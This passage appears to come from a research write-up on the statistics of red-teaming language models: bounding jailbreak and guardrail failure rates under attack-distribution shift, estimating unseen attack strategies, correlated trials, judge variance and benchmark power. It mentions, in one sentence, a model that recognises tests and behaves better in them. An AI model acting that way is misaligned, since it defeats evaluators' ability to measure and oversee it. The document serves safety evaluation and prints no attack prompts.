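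A much larger test would probably expose this model. It wouldn't expose a model whose bad prompts turned up once in a billion draws. If the tester's method can't produce prompts from A, no number of trials will help.

### Three linking assumptions

Let q(x) be the probability that the tester draws prompt x, u(x) the probability that a real attack uses it, and P(x) the model's failure rate on it. The mean failure rate is μ = Σ q(x)P(x) in the test and μ′ = Σ u(x)P(x) in use.

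**Density ratio.** Suppose no prompt is more than B times as common in use as in the test. Then u(x) ≤ B q(x) for every x, and

μ′ = Σ u(x)P(x) ≤ B Σ q(x)P(x) = Bμ.

With B = 10, a failure rate of at most 0.30% in testing implies a rate of at most 3.0% in use. The failure rate can reach this limit if the model fails only on prompts that are ten times as common in use as in testing.

**Total variation.** The total variation distance, d, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It equals the sum of u(x) − q(x) over the prompts that are more common in use. Since P(x) is at most 1, the change of distribution can't add more than that sum to the failure rate:

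μ′ ≤ μ + d

If d is 5 percentage points, the bound is 5.3%.

**Chi-square divergence.** This is the average of (u(x)/q(x) − 1)² over the test distribution. The ratio u(x)/q(x) has a mean of 1 there, so the divergence, χ², is its variance. The difference μ′ − μ is the covariance between this ratio and P(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so

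μ′ ≤ μ + √(χ² Var(P)) ≤ μ + √(χ² μ(1 − μ)).

With χ² = 1 and μ = 0.30%, this gives 5.8%. In the worst case, the prompts that make the model fail are about 19 times as common in use as in the test.

The chi-square bound is a second-moment argument like Chebyshev's, and Cantelli's inequality is a special case of it. Let a be the probability that any given quantity with variance σ² falls at least d below its mean, where d is now a distance, as in the earlier sections. Restricting the distribution to those low values multiplies their probabilities by 1/a and all others by 0, so χ² is 1/a − 1. The restricted mean is at least d lower than the full mean, so the chi-square bound gives d² ≤ (1/a − 1)σ². Solving for a gives Cantelli's inequality, a ≤ σ²/(σ² + d²).

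Under the formula, a change of attacks matters most for models whose failures all come from a few prompts. If every prompt had the same failure rate, Var(P) would be zero and the change wouldn't matter.

The table applies the three formulas to three clean tests. The middle column uses the running example's worst-case bound for 100 independent prompts.

| Upper bound in use | 1,000 independent trials (μ ≤ 0.30%) | 100 prompts, any correlation within prompts (μ ≤ 2.95%) | 10,000 independent trials (μ ≤ 0.03%) |
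|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 10 | 3.0% | 29.5% | 0.3% |
| Total variation at most 5 points | 5.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
| Chi-square divergence at most 1 | 5.8% | 19.9% | 1.8% |

The total variation bound can cover attacks that the tester left out, but a larger test never brings it below d. Suppose 2% of real attacks are of a kind missing from the test and the rest match it. No finite B exists, so the density ratio gives no bound, but d is only 2 points and the total variation bound is 2.3%. If attackers instead use only a tenth of the tested prompts, equally often, B is 10 and the density ratio bound is 3.0%, but d is 90 points, so the total variation bound is at least 90%.

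All three formulas assume that the model fails on a given prompt as often in use as in the test. That would be false for a model that recognised tests and behaved better in them.

### Who could know how far apart the distributions are?

A tester can design the trials to guarantee a density ratio, at least for a limited set of attacks. In the running example, each strategy supplies a fifth of the trials. Attackers who use only those five strategies, and spread their attempts evenly over the 20 goals, can't use any prompt more than five times as often as the tester did. Their average success rate is therefore at most 1.5%, whatever their mix of strategies, but there is no bound for a sixth strategy. For an attacker who sends only one of the 100 prompts, B is 100 and the bound is 29.9%, slightly worse than the 25.9% bound from that prompt's own ten clean responses.

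A developer with records of real attacks could compare each strategy's share of the records with its share of the test. This can show that the distributions are far apart, but not that they are close. If one strategy makes up 40% of real attacks and 10% of the test, then d is at least 30 points and B is at least 4. Even if all the shares match, the prompts within each strategy may be completely different. Training a classifier to tell real prompts from test prompts has the same weakness. If it labels 60% of real prompts and 10% of test prompts as real, then d is at least 50 points. If it can't tell them apart, a better classifier still might.

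Drawing the test prompts at random from recorded attacks avoids the comparison, but the bound then covers only attacks like those in the records, which may omit successful attacks that nobody noticed. The bound also no longer holds if attackers change their methods, as those who learn from earlier attempts will.

Jawad and colleagues treat the malicious and harmless requests in their certification data as separate random samples. Their bound on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses therefore still holds if attacks become more common, as long as the mix of attacks stays the same.

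Kaur used two measures of similarity to compare two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The first measure was based on shared words, with more weight on rare ones, and the second on a neural network's numerical representation of each sentence. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Their similarity to the user queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. The benchmarks also differed from the queries on two measures of the distance between whole distributions, but they differed about as much from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the queries (0.014 to 0.020).

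Kaur acknowledges that ordinary queries are not attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests should differ from everyday use, but it could still resemble what real attackers send. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building it more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The similarity scores also can't be used in any of the three formulas, because a low average similarity can't be converted into a value of B, d or χ².

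### How often will an attack use a new strategy?

A tester can estimate how much of the attackers' repertoire is still unseen. Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some of them. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount that Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to be one he had already seen. His colleague I. J. Good published an analysis of Turing's method in 1953.

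The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next attack uses a strategy not yet seen as the share of trials whose strategy appeared exactly once. If a tester observes 200 independent campaigns with one strategy each, and 30 of the strategies appear only once, the estimate is 30/200, or 15%.

This works because a campaign's strategy is new compared with the other 199 exactly when it appears once among all 200. Any of the campaigns could have come last, so the share of campaigns whose strategy appears once has the same mean as the chance of a new strategy after 199 campaigns. After 200 campaigns, that chance is lower by at most 1/200 on average.

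The 15% estimates how often a new campaign would use an unseen strategy, not how often it would succeed. If all 200 campaigns failed, the exact bound limits a new campaign's chance of success to 1.5%, even if it might use a new strategy. The Good–Turing estimate is useful when the developer has changed the model since those trials and the old results no longer apply. Suppose the developer retests the new model and bounds the success rate of every known strategy at 2%. If attackers choose strategies as before, a new campaign could still succeed up to about 17% of the time, because the unseen strategies might always work.

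With only 200 campaigns, the estimate is rough. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of an unseen strategy is at most

estimate + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/m),

where m is the number of campaigns. For m = 200 and 95% confidence, the margin is 65 percentage points, so the upper bound is 80%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 34,000 campaigns.

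Later results improve on this. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a proof that the unseen probability exceeds its mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−ε²m). Combining that with McAllester and Schapire's limit on how far the estimate can fall below its mean reduces the margin to 33 points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between 0.608/m and 0.617/m. With that error, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 25 points and an upper bound of about 40%. At 99.9% confidence, however, Chebyshev's margin is over 100 points, compared with 47 for the combined bound.

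The estimate also depends on what counts as the same strategy. If every difference in wording made a new strategy, nearly all strategies would appear only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces strategy labels with distances between attacks. An attack then counts as new if it is farther than a chosen distance from every earlier one, and the estimate is the share of sampled attacks with no other sampled attack within that distance. Someone still has to choose a distance that matters for safety.

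### Residual risk in software testing

Software engineers use the same estimate in fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats each part of the program that an input can reach as a species that an ecologist might discover. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines the residual risk of a campaign that found no bugs as the probability that the next input triggers one. If bugs count as species too, that risk can't exceed the probability that the next input discovers a new species.

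*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes the estimate as a basis for security certificates that cover only attackers whose resources and fuzzing tool are no better than the assessor's. A red-teaming result needs a similar restriction.

Adaptive search makes the estimate unreliable. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in this case. An engineer who relies on them might stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer. Red-teamers who keep refining a promising strategy create the same problem, because their repeats reduce the share of strategies seen once while their chance of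 finding something new may be growing.

One correction, the "reset" estimator, counts single appearances only since a recent change in the search. Another makes a separate estimate for each starting input and weights each estimate by how often the fuzzer chooses that input.

Without adaptive search, the Good–Turing estimate can instead be too high, because one run may reach many new parts of a program at once. In Lee and Böhme's illustration, the 100th run enters a rarely used section, and the number of parts reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached a part no other run reached, which gives 3 out of 100. In 24-hour campaigns on eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's.

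The same correction applies to campaigns that try several strategies. If one of the 200 campaigns had used 25 of the 30 strategies that appeared once, and five other campaigns had used one each, only six campaigns would contain a strategy that appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next campaign includes a new strategy would be 6/200, or 3%, instead of 15%.

### Certificates that name their attacks

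A tester can also specify the attack distribution in advance and limit the claim to it. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this for multi-turn conversations, using a framework called C3LLM. For each of 68 harmful goals, they prepared 100 related queries and defined four random procedures for choosing a sequence of them. They then drew 50 conversations per goal and procedure, had a language model judge the responses, and calculated two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. In one procedure, the next query depends on whether the model refused the last one. This doesn't undermine the interval, because each whole conversation is one trial and the conversations are independent.

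Each interval is for the probability that a conversation drawn by that procedure produces a response the judge considers harmful. The procedure can draw up to ten billion sequences of five from the 100 queries, far more than any fixed list of test conversations, but the interval does not apply to conversations that use other queries. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the interval extends to 7.1%.

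The results depended heavily on the procedure. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime goals, the median interval ran from 2.8% to 20.5% under one procedure and from 19.5% to 46.7% under two others. For DeepSeek-R1, the procedure that produced the lowest rates for Claude Sonnet 4 produced the highest, with a median interval of 72.1% to 93.5%. A tester therefore can't pick one procedure as the hardest and assume its bound covers the others.

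The lower ends of these intervals are more widely useful than the upper ends. A real attacker can copy a procedure that works at least 72% of the time, so a high lower bound indicates a risk outside the test. A low upper bound limits the success rate only for attackers who follow the tested procedure.

*Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for specifying attack distributions. The same program that defines the distribution also generates the independent samples for the interval, so anyone can read the program to check which attacks the certificate covers.

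In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) try to avoid sampling attacks. They take a guardrail classifier's internal representations of 10,000 known toxic texts, draw boxes around them, and calculate the classifier's lowest toxicity score anywhere in each box. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier is guaranteed to flag every text whose representation falls in the box, however often attackers use such texts. All three classifiers they tested failed this check, although the points where they failed may not correspond to any real text.

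Even a successful check would have covered only texts inside the boxes. Kezins and colleagues built a single box from 9,900 toxic texts for the largest classifier, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B. The box contained only 23 of the 100 toxic texts they had held back.

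## How correlated are real red-teaming trials, and what do published results support?

The running example has so far used invented correlations, such as 0.5 for responses that share a prompt. In the closest real data, which come from small open models given plain harmful requests, that correlation is about 0.8. At that level, ten responses to one prompt give little more information than one response. Data on trials that share a strategy or an attacker are much scarcer, and developers rarely publish the counts needed to bound the failure rate on new prompts.

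### Shared questions and shared judges

Miller's 2024 measurements come from tests of ability, not from attacks. Miller calculated the standard error of a model's average score first as if all the questions were independent, then allowing for clusters of related questions. The second figure was 3.05 times as large as the first on DROP, where several questions are about the same passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, where each maths problem appears in ten languages. It was only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage.

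Squaring these ratios gives design effects of 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H. MGSM has ten questions in each cluster, which implies a ρ of 0.28. DROP averages about 16 questions per passage, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.5, and RACE-H averages about three, which implies roughly 0.09. Although DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, a tester who used the RACE-H value for DROP would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

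Automated judges add correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer. Here the cluster is one answer, and ρ is the correlation between a judge's verdicts on it, not between attacks. In Zhang and Martinez's repeated judgments, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the easier of the two sets of answers, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Larger judges' verdicts weren't noticeably less correlated than those of small judges.

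If a test uses a single judge, every trial shares that judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much judges affect safety scores, using 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, an MLCommons safety benchmark. Three language models judged each response under several wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall safety score, and another 29% came from judges reacting differently to particular responses or instructions. These shares are rough because there were only three judges, but the judge-related total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

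Running more trials with the same judge can't average out that judge's strictness. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Adding two more wordings and repeating every judgment eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, and would require 120 times as many judgments as the original setup.

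### Repeated responses to harmful prompts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) comes closer to red-teaming. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). A language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

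The results clearly show the clustering. The models complied fully in about 6% of responses on average. If the 20 responses to a prompt had been independent, about 65% of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs would have produced at least one full compliance, but only 454 (13%) did.

Larsen doesn't report ρ, but the published averages are enough to bound it. If k of a prompt's 20 responses are failures, two of them picked at random differ with probability

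2k(20 − k) / (20 × 19).

Averaging this over prompts and dividing by 2μ(1 − μ), the chance that responses to two separately drawn prompts differ, gives 1 − ρ. When partial help counts as a failure, an average of 96.8% of a prompt's responses had the same score, and 17.8% of prompts had mixed scores. From these two figures, the average chance that two responses to the same prompt differ is between 4.0% and 5.5%, compared with 27.7% for separately drawn prompts, so ρ was between 0.80 and 0.86. If only full compliance counts as a failure, the same calculation gives a ρ of roughly 0.65 to 0.75.

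The table compares these values with other measured correlations, including three from earlier sections.

| Trials | What they share | ρ | Ten are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, partial help counts as failure (Larsen) | prompt | 0.80–0.86 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Harmful requests, only full compliance counts (Larsen) | prompt | 0.65–0.75 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Judgments of answers (Zhang and Martinez) | answer | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |
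| Generated maths problems (Qiu) | template | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| DROP questions (Miller) | passage | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| MGSM questions (Miller) | problem | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Answers that name people (*Who Gets Named*) | prompt | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| RACE-H questions (Miller) | passage | about 0.09 | 5.5 |
| Programming tasks (Qiu) | repository | 0.007–0.073 | 6.0–9.4 |

When the correlation is as high as Larsen's, assuming the worst case raises the upper bound on μ only slightly. For 100 independent prompts with ten clean responses each, the worst-case bound was 2.95%. Knowing that ρ was at most 0.86 would lower it to 2.5%.

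The value of ρ for rare failures is less clear. The models Larsen tested failed in 17% of responses under the broad definition and 6% under the narrow one, and the correlation was also lower under the narrow one. ρ might be even lower for a model that fails once in 1,000 responses, or higher after safety fixes that removed only the occasional failures. Larsen also pooled four temperatures and sent each request without an attack strategy, which could change how evenly failures are spread.

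The judge affected the result too. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature zero to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled those responses inconsistently for 9 of the prompts, which makes the model look less consistent than it was. A judge that repeated the same mistake on every response to a prompt would have the opposite effect.

Different prompts may also be correlated if they ask for similar things. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found full compliance in 45.9% of responses to the 112 copyright requests. Those fully compliant responses would make up 5.9% of all responses, nearly all of the full compliance in the study. The average failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many copyright requests the benchmarks included. Sampling more responses to the same 876 prompts would not reduce that dependence.

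Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B a single response matched the most common label among all 20 only 92.5% of the time, while the majority of three matched it 95.1% of the time. This is sensible for classifying individual prompts, but three responses with a correlation of 0.8 give about as much information about the mean failure rate as 1.15 independent ones. To estimate that rate, it is much better to use the same number of responses on new prompts.

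### Shared attackers and shared strategies

The largest public example with many human attackers is the set of 38,961 attacks that Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. In it, 324 paid workers attacked 12 versions of Anthropic's early models. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the number of workers overstates the number of independent sources.

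If those 50 workers contributed about 620 attacks each and the other 274 contributed about 28 each, the design effect would be 1 + 503ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attacks by the same worker. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce the 38,961 attacks to the equivalent of about 6,500 independent ones, and 0.1 would reduce them to about 760. If each worker either always succeeded or never did, the correlation would be 1 and the attacks would be equivalent to only 77 independent ones.

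A bound on the success rate of new workers could therefore be very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, with each worker's average weighted by their number of attacks, gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points if the attacks were independent. The margin would be wider if the 50 busiest workers made unequal numbers of attacks. The calculation also assumes that success didn't affect how many attacks a worker made, which is doubtful because workers chose whether to continue.

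Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, so the failure count that the margin applies to depends on the cut-off an analyst chooses. The data are public, so anyone who chose a cut-off could directly estimate the correlation between trials by the same worker.

Differences in average success between strategies give a rough estimate of the correlation between attacks on different goals that share a strategy. The two attack methods that Feng and colleagues compared on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in about 15% and 27% of attempts. If we treat these methods as two random draws, the estimated variance between strategies is half the squared difference, or 0.0072. Dividing by μ(1 − μ), where μ = 21% is the mean success rate, gives a correlation of about 0.04.

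An estimate from two strategies is barely better than a guess, and researchers tend to publish strategies that work, which probably hides some of the variation. But even a correlation of 0.04 would add about 8 to the design effect in the running example, because so many trials share each strategy.

### Bounds for published results

In Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts drew at least one harmful response in five samples. Kaur treats each prompt as one independent trial and gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that do this. The one-sided upper bound is 2.8%.

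The model card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, but it reports that about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful. If each of the other three flagged prompts had between one and five harmful responses, the total was between 5 and 18 out of 1,640. Treating the responses as independent would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses between 0.6% and 1.6%, depending on the total. The 2.8% bound on the share of failed prompts also applies to this rate, however strongly the responses are correlated.

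In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) used far more repeats, sampling 100 responses at temperature zero to each of 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The next table gives bounds for two of the models, along with results from Claude 2, Larsen's study and the MLCommons benchmark.

| Result | Failures | Prompts × responses | 95% upper bound, all trials independent | 95% upper bound, only prompts independent |
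|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4 prompts, 5–18 responses | 328 × 5 | 0.6–1.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful responses (Broadwater) | about 114 | 90 × 100 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3N E4B, harmful responses (Broadwater) | about 480 | 90 × 100 | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, partial help or full compliance (Larsen) | about 1,310 | 876 × 20 | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| MLCommons, original prompts, average of eight models | about 234 | 264 × 8 | 12.3% | 16.4% |

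Except for Claude 2, the last column treats each prompt's average as one observation and applies Hoeffding's theorem. The bound rises most for GPT-OSS-20B, which had the most responses per prompt and the fewest prompts. An analyst who had the number of failures for each prompt could estimate ρ and probably get a lower figure. The last column also assumes that the testers drew their prompts independently from the population of interest. The MLCommons prompts were not a random sample, and AdvBench and HarmBench are collections their makers assembled, so even these bounds are optimistic for new attacks.

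The definition of failure matters at least as much as the clustering. Broadwater found harmful content in 1.3% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses and 5.4% of Gemma's. If responses that merely lacked a clear refusal also count as failures, the rates rise to 1.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.5% for Gemma. If incoherent text counts too, GPT-OSS-20B's rate rises to 7.8%. Gemma's failure rate is therefore 2.5 to 11.4 times GPT-OSS-20B's, depending on the definition.

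Broadwater argues that shallow testing hides failures that repeated sampling reveals. More samples do give each prompt more chances to fail at least once, but they don't change the expected average failure rate. Yet for the same prompts and temperature, Gemma's average safety score was 0.978 with three responses per prompt and about 0.88 with a hundred, as calculated on the same scale from that run's labels. If responses were independent, the standard error of the first score would be less than 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two runs may have generated or scored responses differently.

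Developers' own reports rarely give enough data for even this much analysis. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found exact numbers of both failures and trials for only one binary harm rate. None of the nine reported how the trials depended on each other.

### How much can benchmarks detect?

Kaur also checked whether each of eight safety benchmarks is large enough to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Kaur measured this by statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Kaur assumed that the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, then simulated 8,000 comparisons for each benchmark, using a one-sided test with a 5% error rate.

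| Benchmark | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest is the smallest of the eight benchmarks and SafetyBench is the largest. Reaching the usual 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Only the number of prompts differs between benchmarks in this calculation, so the figures don't measure prompt quality. The benchmarks also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

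The 1% rate is also an assumption, which Kaur considers defensible for frontier models. Smaller models can fail much more often. The four that Larsen tested gave at least partial help in 7.5% to 21.5% of responses to prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. At an assumed rate of 8%, four of Kaur's eight benchmarks have enough power to detect a halving of the failure rate.

The 3,700 figure applies if the two models' results are independent. Sending both models the same prompts would reduce it, by roughly half if their scores had a correlation of 0.5. Writing prompts from shared templates would raise it again.

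A benchmark too small to compare two models can still put a useful bound on one model's failure rate. Seven of the eight benchmarks have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate after a clean result, if the prompts are independent. They are much too small to rule out rarer failures. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would have a 73.1% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 59.4% chance on AdvBench.

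### What a report needs to include

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, including the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the responses per prompt, ρ, and bounds with and without an adjustment for clustering. Kaur specifies that ρ should be "estimated from the run, or an upper bound", but after a test with no failures, only an upper bound is possible. A single ρ is also not enough for a test like the running example, which needs separate values for prompts, goals and strategies.

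Publishing the individual scores would be simpler. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that calculates confidence intervals from a table with one row per response, showing the item, model, score and repeat number. Adding columns for the goal, strategy, attacker and judge would let readers group the trials to fit their question. The software uses a bootstrap for clusters, which doesn't work after a clean test, but readers could calculate the other bounds from the same table. The developer could replace dangerous prompts with code numbers, because the bounds depend only on which trials share a prompt.

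Some of the necessary information isn't in the scores:

| Information | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| How the tester chose the goals, strategies and prompts, and from what list | Deciding which new attacks the bound covers, and which trials are independent |
| Whether attempts depended on earlier results, and where each campaign began and ended | Choosing between a bound on the attempts made and one on new campaigns |
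| The rule for stopping, and any earlier runs, patches or discarded strategies | Correcting for results that the tester selected after seeing them |
| The judge's instructions and the share of real failures it catches | Converting flagged failures into real ones |
| The evidence behind any assumed limit on ρ | Checking a bound that is lower than the worst case |

Testers can report most of this without extra work if they record it during the test. The judge's error rate is an exception, because someone has to label a set of real failures first.

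### Finding failures or estimating rates?

Many red-teamers could object that their job is to find failures so that the developer can fix them, not to estimate a failure rate, and that a good search doesn't sample at random. Ganguli and colleagues showed each worker two responses at every turn and asked for the more harmful one, partly to find weaknesses faster. If a single response fails 10% of the time, at least one of two independent responses fails 19% of the time, so this choice helps workers find more failures but makes their success rate less representative. Following up a promising approach has the same effect. Broadwater distinguishes adversarial testing, which is good at finding weaknesses, from repeated sampling of a fixed set of prompts, which can estimate how often they occur.

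The objection holds for failures that a search finds. One reproducible failure proves that the model can fail, however many attempts it took to find, and a developer can start work on it without knowing ρ. To measure how often the new strategy works, the developer can test it on fresh goals.

It doesn't help a developer who presents an unsuccessful search as evidence of safety. That argument depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find, which is itself a rate. Kaur suggests trying the search on a reference model with a known weakness, which would measure that rate. If 18 of 20 independent campaigns found the weakness, the developer could say with 95% confidence that a campaign of this kind finds it at least 71% of the time. The difficult part is choosing a weakness that is as hard to find as the ones the developer is worried about.
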